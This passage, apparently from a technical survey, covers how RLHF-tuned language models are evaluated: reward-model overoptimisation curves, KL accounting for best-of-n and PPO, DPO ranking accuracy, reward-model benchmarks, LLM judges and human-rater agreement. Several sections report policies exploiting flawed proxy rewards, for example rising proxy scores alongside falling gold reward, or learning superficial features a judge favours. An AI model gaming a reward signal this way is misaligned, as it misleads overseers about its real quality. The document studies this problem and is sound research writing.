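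Coste and colleagues reproduced the overall pattern with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. They also ran versions with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between people. When they used PPO against a single reward model trained on these noisy labels, they had to raise the KL penalty to 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and this lowered the gold reward considerably. They also trained five reward models from different random starts and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. With either rule, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation.

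In the best-of-n results, the size of the reported gain depends on the unit. With noisy labels and 12,500 samples, using several reward models instead of one raised the final gold reward by up to about 75%. On the same runs, the win rate of several reward models against one, as judged by the gold model, was only about 58%. The percentage gain depends on where zero lies on the gold model's scale, and the win rate ignores the size of each difference.

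### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found a formula for the gold reward under each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and let R be the gold reward relative to the initial policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The logarithm is natural. The constant α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) The researchers found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the first after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL, and then found that it still fitted new data at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The second can't be right close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

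With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks where its slope, α − β − β·log d, is zero. At that point log d = 1.5, so d is about 4.5 and the gold reward is about 1.8. The gold reward falls back to zero where log d = α/β = 2.5, or d is about 12. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grows roughly linearly with d, so the table simply sets it equal to d.

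| KL (nats) | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

Between 4 and 64 nats, the proxy reward quadruples while the gold reward falls slightly. A study that used the proxy reward at the end of this run would report its largest gain even though the policy is no better than the SFT model.

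The peak is fairly flat. Stopping at half the best KL gives a gold reward about 5% below the peak, and stopping at twice the best KL gives one about 8% below. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to about 106 nats and raises the gold reward there to 3.1. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while a single α fitted the reinforcement learning runs for every proxy size. A safe stopping point for one reward model may therefore be wrong for another.

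The starting policy also affects the gain. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, though the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. A smaller reported gain can thus mean that the SFT model was better to begin with.

### Plotting reward against KL

A reward gain alone doesn't show how far the policy moved from the SFT model. Two teams could stop the same run at different points and report different gains. If they plot reward against KL divergence from the SFT model, readers can compare training methods at equal distance and see whether reward has begun to fall. Distance also matters because a policy that stays close to its reference model is likely to keep more of that model's abilities, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n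 Alignment Policy*.

Best-of-n has no training run, but it still produces a new distribution over answers, so it has a KL divergence too. Studies usually calculate it from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, we can rank the model's possible answers by reward and let u be the chance that a random answer ranks no higher than a given one. For random answers, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is highest near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers, or log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

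This argument treats the answers as a continuum. Beirami and colleagues prove that when answers are discrete, as real ones are, the formula gives only an upper limit on the true KL. In their example, a model gives each of two answers half the time. Best-of-10 almost always returns the better one, and its true KL is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. The true KL never exceeds log 2 however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the model rarely writes the same answer twice among its n samples, as with long free-form replies. For short factual answers, it puts best-of-n too far to the right on the plot and makes it look less efficient than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate that uses the probability of the chosen answer.

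When the reward model that picks the best of n answers also judges them against single answers from the original model, the win rate of best-of-n can't exceed n/(n + 1). The opponent's answer is one more draw from the same model, so without ties it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring highest. Best-of-99 can win up to 99% of comparisons this way, even if the reward model's scores are unrelated to human preferences.

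For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, researchers have to estimate KL from samples. The plain average of the log-probability ratios is noisy and can come out negative, so Coste and colleagues use half the average of the squared log ratios. The two estimates are close when the policy has changed little, but diverge as the change grows. They give 0.19 and 0.17 for the earlier policy that moved from 50/50 to 80/20, but if the log ratio is 10 on every sampled answer, the plain average is 10 and the squared version is 50. Coste and colleagues therefore warn that their PPO and best-of-n plots have different KL scales.

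Even with exact values, KL is a poor basis for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise, so a plot of gold reward against KL would favour best-of-n. Some changes to the policy may increase KL without affecting reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

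### DPO overoptimises too

DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no proxy score for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same rise and fall still occurs. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which put the same implied reward gap into different loss functions. For each, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint. Instead of gold reward, they measured the win rate against the dataset's own summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

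The win rate rose with KL and then fell for all three methods. Under looser constraints, it often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points near 50%. The overall shape of the curves is therefore better evidence than the difference between any two points.

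The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a peak followed by a decline, but they do not establish that the formula should include a logarithm. Unlike a gold reward, a win rate has to stay between 0% and 100%, so the formula can hold only over a limited range. It also needs an added constant, because the SFT model already has a win rate above zero.

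Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how weakly the preference pairs constrain the policy. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, with one labeller preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest for any policy that also gives them equal probability, including one that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged.

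### Preference data as a ceiling

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but they had no simple rule for how much higher. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September. In their model, gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, then

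gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

Both limits follow from the fact that the highest of m draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2·log m) above average. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, so no method can use them to identify an answer better than the best of those. A policy allowed K nats of KL divergence can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers. The smaller of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues give a method that achieves this growth rate, up to a constant factor.

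For example, with p at 1% and 100,000 comparisons, the data limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and allowing more than about 7.6 nats of KL can't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 14%. Below the data limit, four times as much KL doubles the maximum gain, so one method can seem twice as good as another just because its developers let the policy move further.

The theorem limits how high the gold reward can go but does not describe the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. The method in the proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the data, so optimising harder never lowers the expected gold reward, whereas with a trained reward model it can.

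To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain across ten dataset sizes. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish between the two, while M explained only 57%. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the tests favoured the square root. The experiment gives strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It used no human labels, and instead of training policies, the researchers selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had written.

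In the paper's plots, gold gains are in units of a fixed standard deviation of the gold scores, but each proxy's gains are in units of that proxy's own standard deviation. The vertical distance between a proxy curve and a gold curve is therefore not a difference on a shared scale.

### Independent reward models as judges

Only synthetic experiments have a gold model that is right by definition. In other experiments, an independent reward model may share some of the training reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues list this kind of correlation as one reason their results might not carry over to real training.

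An independent reward model is more useful the fewer errors it shares with the proxy, the reward model used to select answers. Suppose each model's score is the sum of true quality (variance 1), an error both models share (variance 0.5) and an error of its own (variance 0.5), all independent and normally distributed. If researchers select answers that the proxy scores 1 point above average, true quality rises by only 0.5 points on average. The independent model shows an average gain of 0.75 points, so it overstates the improvement by 0.25 points, half as much as the proxy does.

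Some independent reward models learn from far more human data than a single research team could collect. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional leaderboard score before enough people have voted on it. Arena trained the reward model on millions of its visitors' votes. To rate a new model, AutoEval samples real prompts from the site, each with an existing model's answer, and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and AutoEval converts the gap into a probability, as in the expected win rate. Arena treats each probability as a fractional vote, combines these with human votes on other models, and computes ratings by its usual method. It labels the score as AutoEval and updates it once enough people have voted.

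Because the votes are probabilities, the scale of the reward model's scores affects the rating. If the reward model gives a new model a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, the new model is rated about 70 points ahead of its opponent. Doubling all the reward scores would leave the same answer ahead in every pair, but it would raise the probability to 69% and the lead to 141 points. Arena lists calibration and ties among the problems it had to handle in training.

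Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained only on earlier data. AutoEval's rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with those from human votes. In comparisons among more than 40 models, it identified the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when the gap was more than 15. These gaps are small, since 10 points corresponds to a win rate of 51.4% and 15 points to 52.2%. Arena also reports that its reward model for text predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges. All of these figures come from Arena itself.

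They also describe models whose developers had no chance to optimise against AutoEval, which may change now that scores are public. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation with live votes. This amounts to best-of-n sampling with models in place of answers, so the winner's AutoEval score will tend to be too high, especially when the pool is large. A team that picks its best checkpoint this way should use new human votes, not the AutoEval scores it selected on, to measure the gain it reports.

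## Accuracy on fixed preference pairs

To measure accuracy on fixed preference pairs, researchers hold back part of a preference dataset and count how often a model agrees with the labels. This takes less work than measuring a win rate, because nobody has to judge new answers, and the result is exactly repeatable.

### Four measurements on one pair

Researchers compute four common measurements on such pairs:

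- **Reward-model accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.
- **Implicit-reward accuracy** does the same with the reward that a DPO policy implies. A pair counts as correct if training raised the chosen answer's log-probability by more than the rejected answer's. The gap between the two implied rewards is the preference margin (or reward margin).
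- **The log-probability margin** is the chosen answer's log-probability under the policy minus the rejected answer's.
- **Ranking accuracy** is the share of pairs in which that margin is zero or more.

Suppose a labeller chose a 40-token answer over a 25-token one, and β is 0.1.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Log-probability under the SFT model | −60 | −50 |
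| Log-probability under the tuned policy | −58 | −53 |

| Measurement | Calculation | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy | 1.2 − 1.5 | −0.3 | No |
| Implicit-reward accuracy | 0.1 × [(−58 + 60) − (−53 + 50)] | +0.5 | Yes |
| Log-probability margin | −58 + 53 | −5 nats | (no verdict) |
| Ranking accuracy | Is −5 at least 0? | No | No |
| Ranking accuracy, per token | −58/40 + 53/25 | +0.67 | Yes |

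The SFT model was about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one, and training reduced this to about 148 times. Implicit-reward accuracy counts the pair as a success because the ratio fell, while ranking accuracy counts it as a failure because the tuned policy is still more likely to write the rejected answer. Implicit-reward accuracy can therefore be high after very little training, since every pair starts as a tie and any small shift toward the chosen answer makes it a success.

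The last row divides each log-probability by the answer's length. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long answers have low probabilities even when each word is likely. Labellers often choose the longer answer, so this penalty lowers ranking accuracy. Dividing by length removes the penalty, but there is no standard way to sample from length-adjusted probabilities, so the adjusted figure describes the policy's behaviour less directly.

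### Why tuned policies rank so many pairs wrongly

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that tuned policies often fail to rank the chosen answer higher, even though DPO's loss rewards a policy for favouring chosen answers. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with human preferences, four well-known tuned models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, had ranking accuracies of 40–42%. With the length adjustment, the range was 53–54%, barely above chance.

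For comparison, Chen and colleagues worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, the best policy under the RLHF or DPO objective has

log-probability margin = SFT model's margin + (1/β) × ln(α / (1 − α))

In the invented pair, the SFT model's margin is −10. If 80% of raters prefer the chosen answer, the formula adds 13.9 to the margin and the ranking becomes correct. If only 60% prefer it, the formula adds 4.1, so even a perfectly trained policy would give the rejected answer the higher probability, and a wrong ranking does not necessarily mean that training failed.

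The ideal accuracies for the four models were nevertheless far above the real ones. Without the length adjustment, the median ideal accuracy was between 93% and 99% across a range of β values. These ideal accuracies are probably too high, because the researchers set α just below 1 where the recorded raters all agreed, and a few raters can agree on a pair that would divide a larger group.

To see what happens during training, the team ran DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with three models of up to 7 billion parameters. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss fell steadily. But when the held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the SFT model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the preference margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

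This follows from the loss function. If the SFT model favours the rejected answer by c nats, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss on that pair falls to −ln[logistic(βc)]. In the invented pair, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47 but would have to reach 0.31. If c were 50 instead of 10, it would have to reach 0.007, which means fitting that one label with 99.3% confidence. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs that were hardest to correct had much longer answers.

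### When ranking accuracy and win rate part ways

Chen and colleagues also measured the Pythia model's win rate, or how often GPT-4 preferred its newly generated answers, using 500 prompts at successive points in DPO training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving, so a developer who tracked only the fixed pairs would not have seen the decline.

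In a second experiment, they varied the weight of the SFT model's probabilities in the loss from zero to twice its normal value. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when this weight was high. The researchers suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining, though they did not test this explanation directly. The win-rate experiments used one small model and one dataset, so they don't show at what distance the two metrics will stop moving together in another run.

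The tuned models in this study date from 2023 and early 2024. Later experiments examined the reward model's rankings instead of the policy's, and compared reward-model accuracy with the results of actual training.

### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test with human judges in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which includes 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from Arena's visitors, then checked whether its scores predicted the quality of tuned policies.

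The experiment used one starting model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and nine reward models. The starting model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all of them, and for each prompt the answer it scored highest became the chosen answer, paired with a lower-ranked one picked at random. Training the starting model with DPO on each of the nine resulting datasets produced nine policies that differed only in the reward model behind their data. Visitors to Arena then compared these policies with one another and with three untuned Llama models, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

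| Reward model | Accuracy on human preference pairs | Arena score of the tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| (starting model, no tuning) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
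| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Four policies scored below the starting model, but by less than the uncertainty in the scores. The same training recipe therefore gave a clear gain or none, depending on the reward model.

Of the measures that Frick and colleagues tried, accuracy on human preference pairs best predicted the policies' scores. The correlation between accuracy and score in the table is 0.71, but with only nine policies the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Some cases go against the trend. The OffsetBias model's policy gained 22 points, even though the model is right less often than a rule that always picks the longer answer, which is right on 59.8% of the pairs.

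Scores on RewardBench, the established benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the results. How accurately a reward model ranked 20 well-known models had almost no correlation with the results. That ranking depends on averages over thousands of pairs, whereas training uses the reward model's output on each pair separately. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the results, up to 0.80, when the team measured it on each reward model's weaker categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

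The benchmark pairs and the final votes both came from Arena, so a reward model that shared Arena visitors' tastes had an advantage on both. The policies learned by DPO from a fixed set of answers, so they had little opportunity to find new answers that a reward model overrates, as policies trained with PPO do.

### Best-of-n sampling and PPO use different information

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more reward models and included PPO. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Here the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer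 to another.

Benchmark scores predicted performance in best-of-n sampling well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

The results were different with PPO, which the researchers used to train the same SFT model, with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, against 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, about level with a DPO model trained on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models came from a different model family than the policy or were trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise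 developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. These results come from standard tests, so they don't show how people would have judged the policies.

The difference arises partly because best-of-n needs only the order of the scores, while PPO also uses the gaps between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of those gaps through reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to one prompt.

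Suppose a policy writes good and bad answers equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are 100% accurate, and both would pick the good answer in best-of-n. But in policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the push towards an answer is proportional to its score minus the average score. For the good answer, that difference is 0.5 with the first reward model and 0.01 with the second, so the second trains the policy 50 times more slowly at the start.

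Multiplying the second model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Variance can still be low after rescaling if the reward model separates good answers from terrible ones but gives almost equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so this minimum time doubles if the variance falls to an eighth. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores a single good answer far above all the others.

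They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. One ranked answers exactly as the gold model did, but the researchers had squeezed its scores together, and it raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the artificially squeezed one strongly affects them.

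Accuracy matters more in longer runs. In the same experiment, training on an imperfect reward model brought faster early gains than training on the gold reward, but those gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. Among publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance increased that model's own score the most but did not achieve the highest gold reward, because the model was inaccurate. Which reward model performs best can therefore depend on how long a study trains.

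The stored pairs can also differ from the answers that the reward model has to score during policy training. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs from a public dataset. It agreed with the gold model on 76.2% of the dataset's other pairs, but on only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. When they trained it on the policy's own answers instead, it agreed on 63.0% of the dataset's pairs and 66.0% of the policy's. Which version ranks higher therefore depends on which pairs are used to test them.

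### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The two models' accuracies differed by less than 1 percentage point on each of three benchmarks, including pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations (65.1% and 65.2%) and RewardBench 2 (88.5% and 87.9%). The RewardBench 2 figures are for single pairs, where guessing gives 50%, so they are not comparable with the benchmark's usual scores.

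Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B as the judge in one run and RRM-32B in the other. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average on a set of standard tests improved from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' explanations. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the better reply is the more sympathetic one. A judge chooses it because it has bullet points. The verdict is correct, but a policy trained by this judge may learn to add bullet points. They call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose explanation misses the real reason. On HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks, it was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

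They then counted a verdict as correct only if its explanation was also sound. Across the judges they tested, this stricter score correlated with the quality of the trained policies at between 0.92 and 0.96, while ordinary accuracy correlated at between 0.22 and 0.38. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the judges' accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between about 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow can hardly predict large differences. Another model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference explanations for two of the benchmarks and merged human reviewers' comments for the third. It also decided whether each judge's explanation matched the reference, although the team checked its decisions against human annotators.

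Lai and colleagues got more direct evidence by training new judges, rewarding some for correct verdicts alone and others only when the explanation was also sound. Policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judges averaged 59.4 when the judge was rewarded for verdicts alone and 61.7 when its explanation also had to be sound. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 57.6 and 59.7. One result fits the theory less well. Training the larger judge on verdicts alone lowered its stricter score on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with it did no worse than the policy trained with the original judge (59.4 against 59.1).

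### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

Some studies validate a judge by the correlation between its scores and reference scores over a whole dataset. This correlation can be high even if the judge always scores the worse answer to a prompt higher. In an invented example, two answers to an easy prompt have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the judge scores them 0.8 and 0.9. Two answers to a hard prompt have true qualities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge scores them 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation over all four answers is 0.95 because the judge correctly scores the answers to the easy prompt well above those to the hard prompt, even though it ranks the two answers to each prompt in the wrong order.

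*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 Arena prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 graded every answer from 0 to 100. Its grades correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, but at only 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's grades and 81% in the reference scores. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributes only about an eighth of the overall correlation.

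GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random choice. The average quality of its picks was only 21.0% of the way from a random choice to a perfect one. One reason is that it used only about 20 distinct grades, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons. If all the answers to a prompt tie, their reward variance is zero, so a policy trained with reinforcement learning would get no signal from that prompt.

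Accuracy on pairs avoids the first problem because both answers belong to the same prompt, but it can still mix easy and hard comparisons. A judge that is right on 95% of easy pairs and 50% of close ones has an overall accuracy of 86% if four-fifths of the pairs are easy. If the policy's own answers are all close in quality, the same judge does no better than chance on them.

Landesberg also asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly instead of grading them separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and its choices captured 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1%. The overall figures were raised by 500 pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer. In stricter tests with four answers, direct comparison did not always help. Most of the candidate answers in the main test also came from different models or system prompts, whereas a reward model in RLHF has to distinguish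 between several answers from one policy.

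## Judgements by human raters

Researchers train reward models on human choices and check them against more human choices. A human evaluation tests the tuned model directly by having people judge its new answers. The result still depends on who those people are, what instructions they follow and which mistakes they can spot in the time they have.

### Running an evaluation

The first step is choosing the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues tested the InstructGPT models on about 3,200 prompts, with fewer than two per customer on average, so a few heavy users could not dominate the result. The mix of tasks also affects the result. In a related set of prompts from the same project, 46% asked for a piece of writing such as a story or an advert, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. On such prompts, a model's skill at short factual answers has little effect on its ratings.

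Researchers then recruit and train raters. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, hired freelancers and gave them paid training on summaries that the researchers had already judged. They kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that partly measured how well they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Selecting raters this way makes the labels more consistent, but the resulting win rate reflects the preferences of people chosen partly because they share the researchers' taste.

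The instructions tell raters how to weigh different qualities. In the final InstructGPT evaluation, a less truthful or harmless answer could beat a safer one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. The instructions can also shape the tuned model. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and they suspect this is one reason InstructGPT hedges too much on simple questions. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post. A rater who has already read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous.

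Raters should not know which model wrote which answer, and the order of the answers should be random. Suppose two models are equally good, but raters pick the left-hand answer without reading on 20% of pairs. If the tuned model's answer is always on the left, it wins 60% of comparisons. Random order brings this back to 50%. Even with random order, careless rating shrinks real differences, so a model that attentive raters would prefer 70% of the time wins only 66%.

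*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) checked for careless raters by sometimes pairing an answer with one written for a different prompt. Raters gave the misplaced answer the lower score more than 97% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also watched for gradual changes in their raters' standards by including, in most batches, comparisons between the SFT model's summaries and the Reddit posters' own. A shift in how often raters preferred one to the other would have suggested such a change.

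Raters can choose between answers, grade each one, or do both. InstructGPT's labellers graded each answer from 1 to 7, then ranked all the answers to the prompt, with ties allowed. Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare two summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. Hosking and colleagues showed raters two answers side by side but asked for a separate grade for each.

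The last step is to combine the judgements. Hosking and colleagues averaged four grades per answer. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per training comparison, so that a fixed budget would cover more comparisons.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of this agreement would occur even if both were guessing, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

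kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2 picks tuned model | Rater 2 picks opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks tuned model | 55 | 15 |
| Rater 1 picks opponent | 15 | 15 |

The two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs. Each picks the tuned model 70% of the time, so by chance they would agree on 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.29.

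The same judgements can also give a kappa of 0.40 if the researchers record "left" or "right" instead of the model's name. If the order was random, each rater picks each side about half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% while raw agreement stays at 70%. A paper that reports kappa for pairwise choices should therefore state which categories it used.

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, lists two other common measures, Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles graded scales and missing ratings. Hosking and colleagues used a fourth, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives much higher values for rare events. If two raters each flag 5 of 100 answers as refusals and agree on 2 of them, raw agreement is 94%, Cohen's kappa is 0.37, and AC1 is 0.93. Hosking and colleagues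 report AC1 values from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which are not comparable with kappas from other papers.

In the InstructGPT project, labellers who had produced training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.45 if chance agreement is 50%. Agreement on summaries was similar, at 72%. Agreement depends on how close the answers are. Stiennon and colleagues report about 85% for their best raters on the easiest comparisons and 65% for their weakest raters on the hardest, where both summaries came from the same tuned policy. Agreement can therefore fall during a project because the models have become harder to tell apart, even if the raters are as careful as before.

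More raters per pair make the labels more reliable. If each rater independently picks the better summary 83% of the time, two raters agree on 72% of pairs, and the majority of three agrees with a fourth on 78%. The measured result was close, with the majority of three labels raising agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But raters who all overlook the same mistake will also agree with one another, so high agreement does not show that the verdicts are right. The same statistics apply to agreement between LLM judges and people, which the next section covers.

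### Summarising Reddit posts, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on about 65,000 human comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of their feedback-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model ten times as large, and roughly 70% for a feedback-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters.

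The tuned models wrote longer summaries, which raters tended to prefer. When Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to control for length, the larger model's win rate fell to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

Their graded scores describe the gain in other units:

| Measure | Tuned model | SFT model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the poster's summary (1.3 billion parameters, against an SFT model ten times as large) | 61% | 43% | 18 percentage points |
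| Perfect overall grade, 7 out of 7, on Reddit posts (both 6.7 billion) | 45% | 20% | 25 percentage points |
| Mean overall grade on news articles (both 6.7 billion) | 5.25 | 4.41 | 0.84 points |

A writer could report the second row as "more than twice as many perfect summaries" and the third as a gain of 14% of the scale's range. The rows cover different models and texts, so they do not isolate the effect of the scale, but they do show how much freedom researchers have in choosing a headline figure.

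Grades and comparisons also follow different rules. Under the grading instructions, a summary that mentioned anything absent from the post, however minor, could get at most 5 for accuracy, but it could still win a comparison if the other summary was worse. Grades are capped at 7, so they cannot show which of two summaries is better when both get a 7. The posters' own summaries got this perfect grade 23% of the time.

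Raters preferred the larger tuned model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones. On news articles, which the model had not trained on, its summaries received a mean grade of 5.25, below the 5.54 for the human-written references, which were nearly twice as long. The references were still easy to beat, since copying an article's first three sentences scored 6.23. Stiennon and colleagues checked this surprising result and found that many references left out a key point or included facts that were not in the article.

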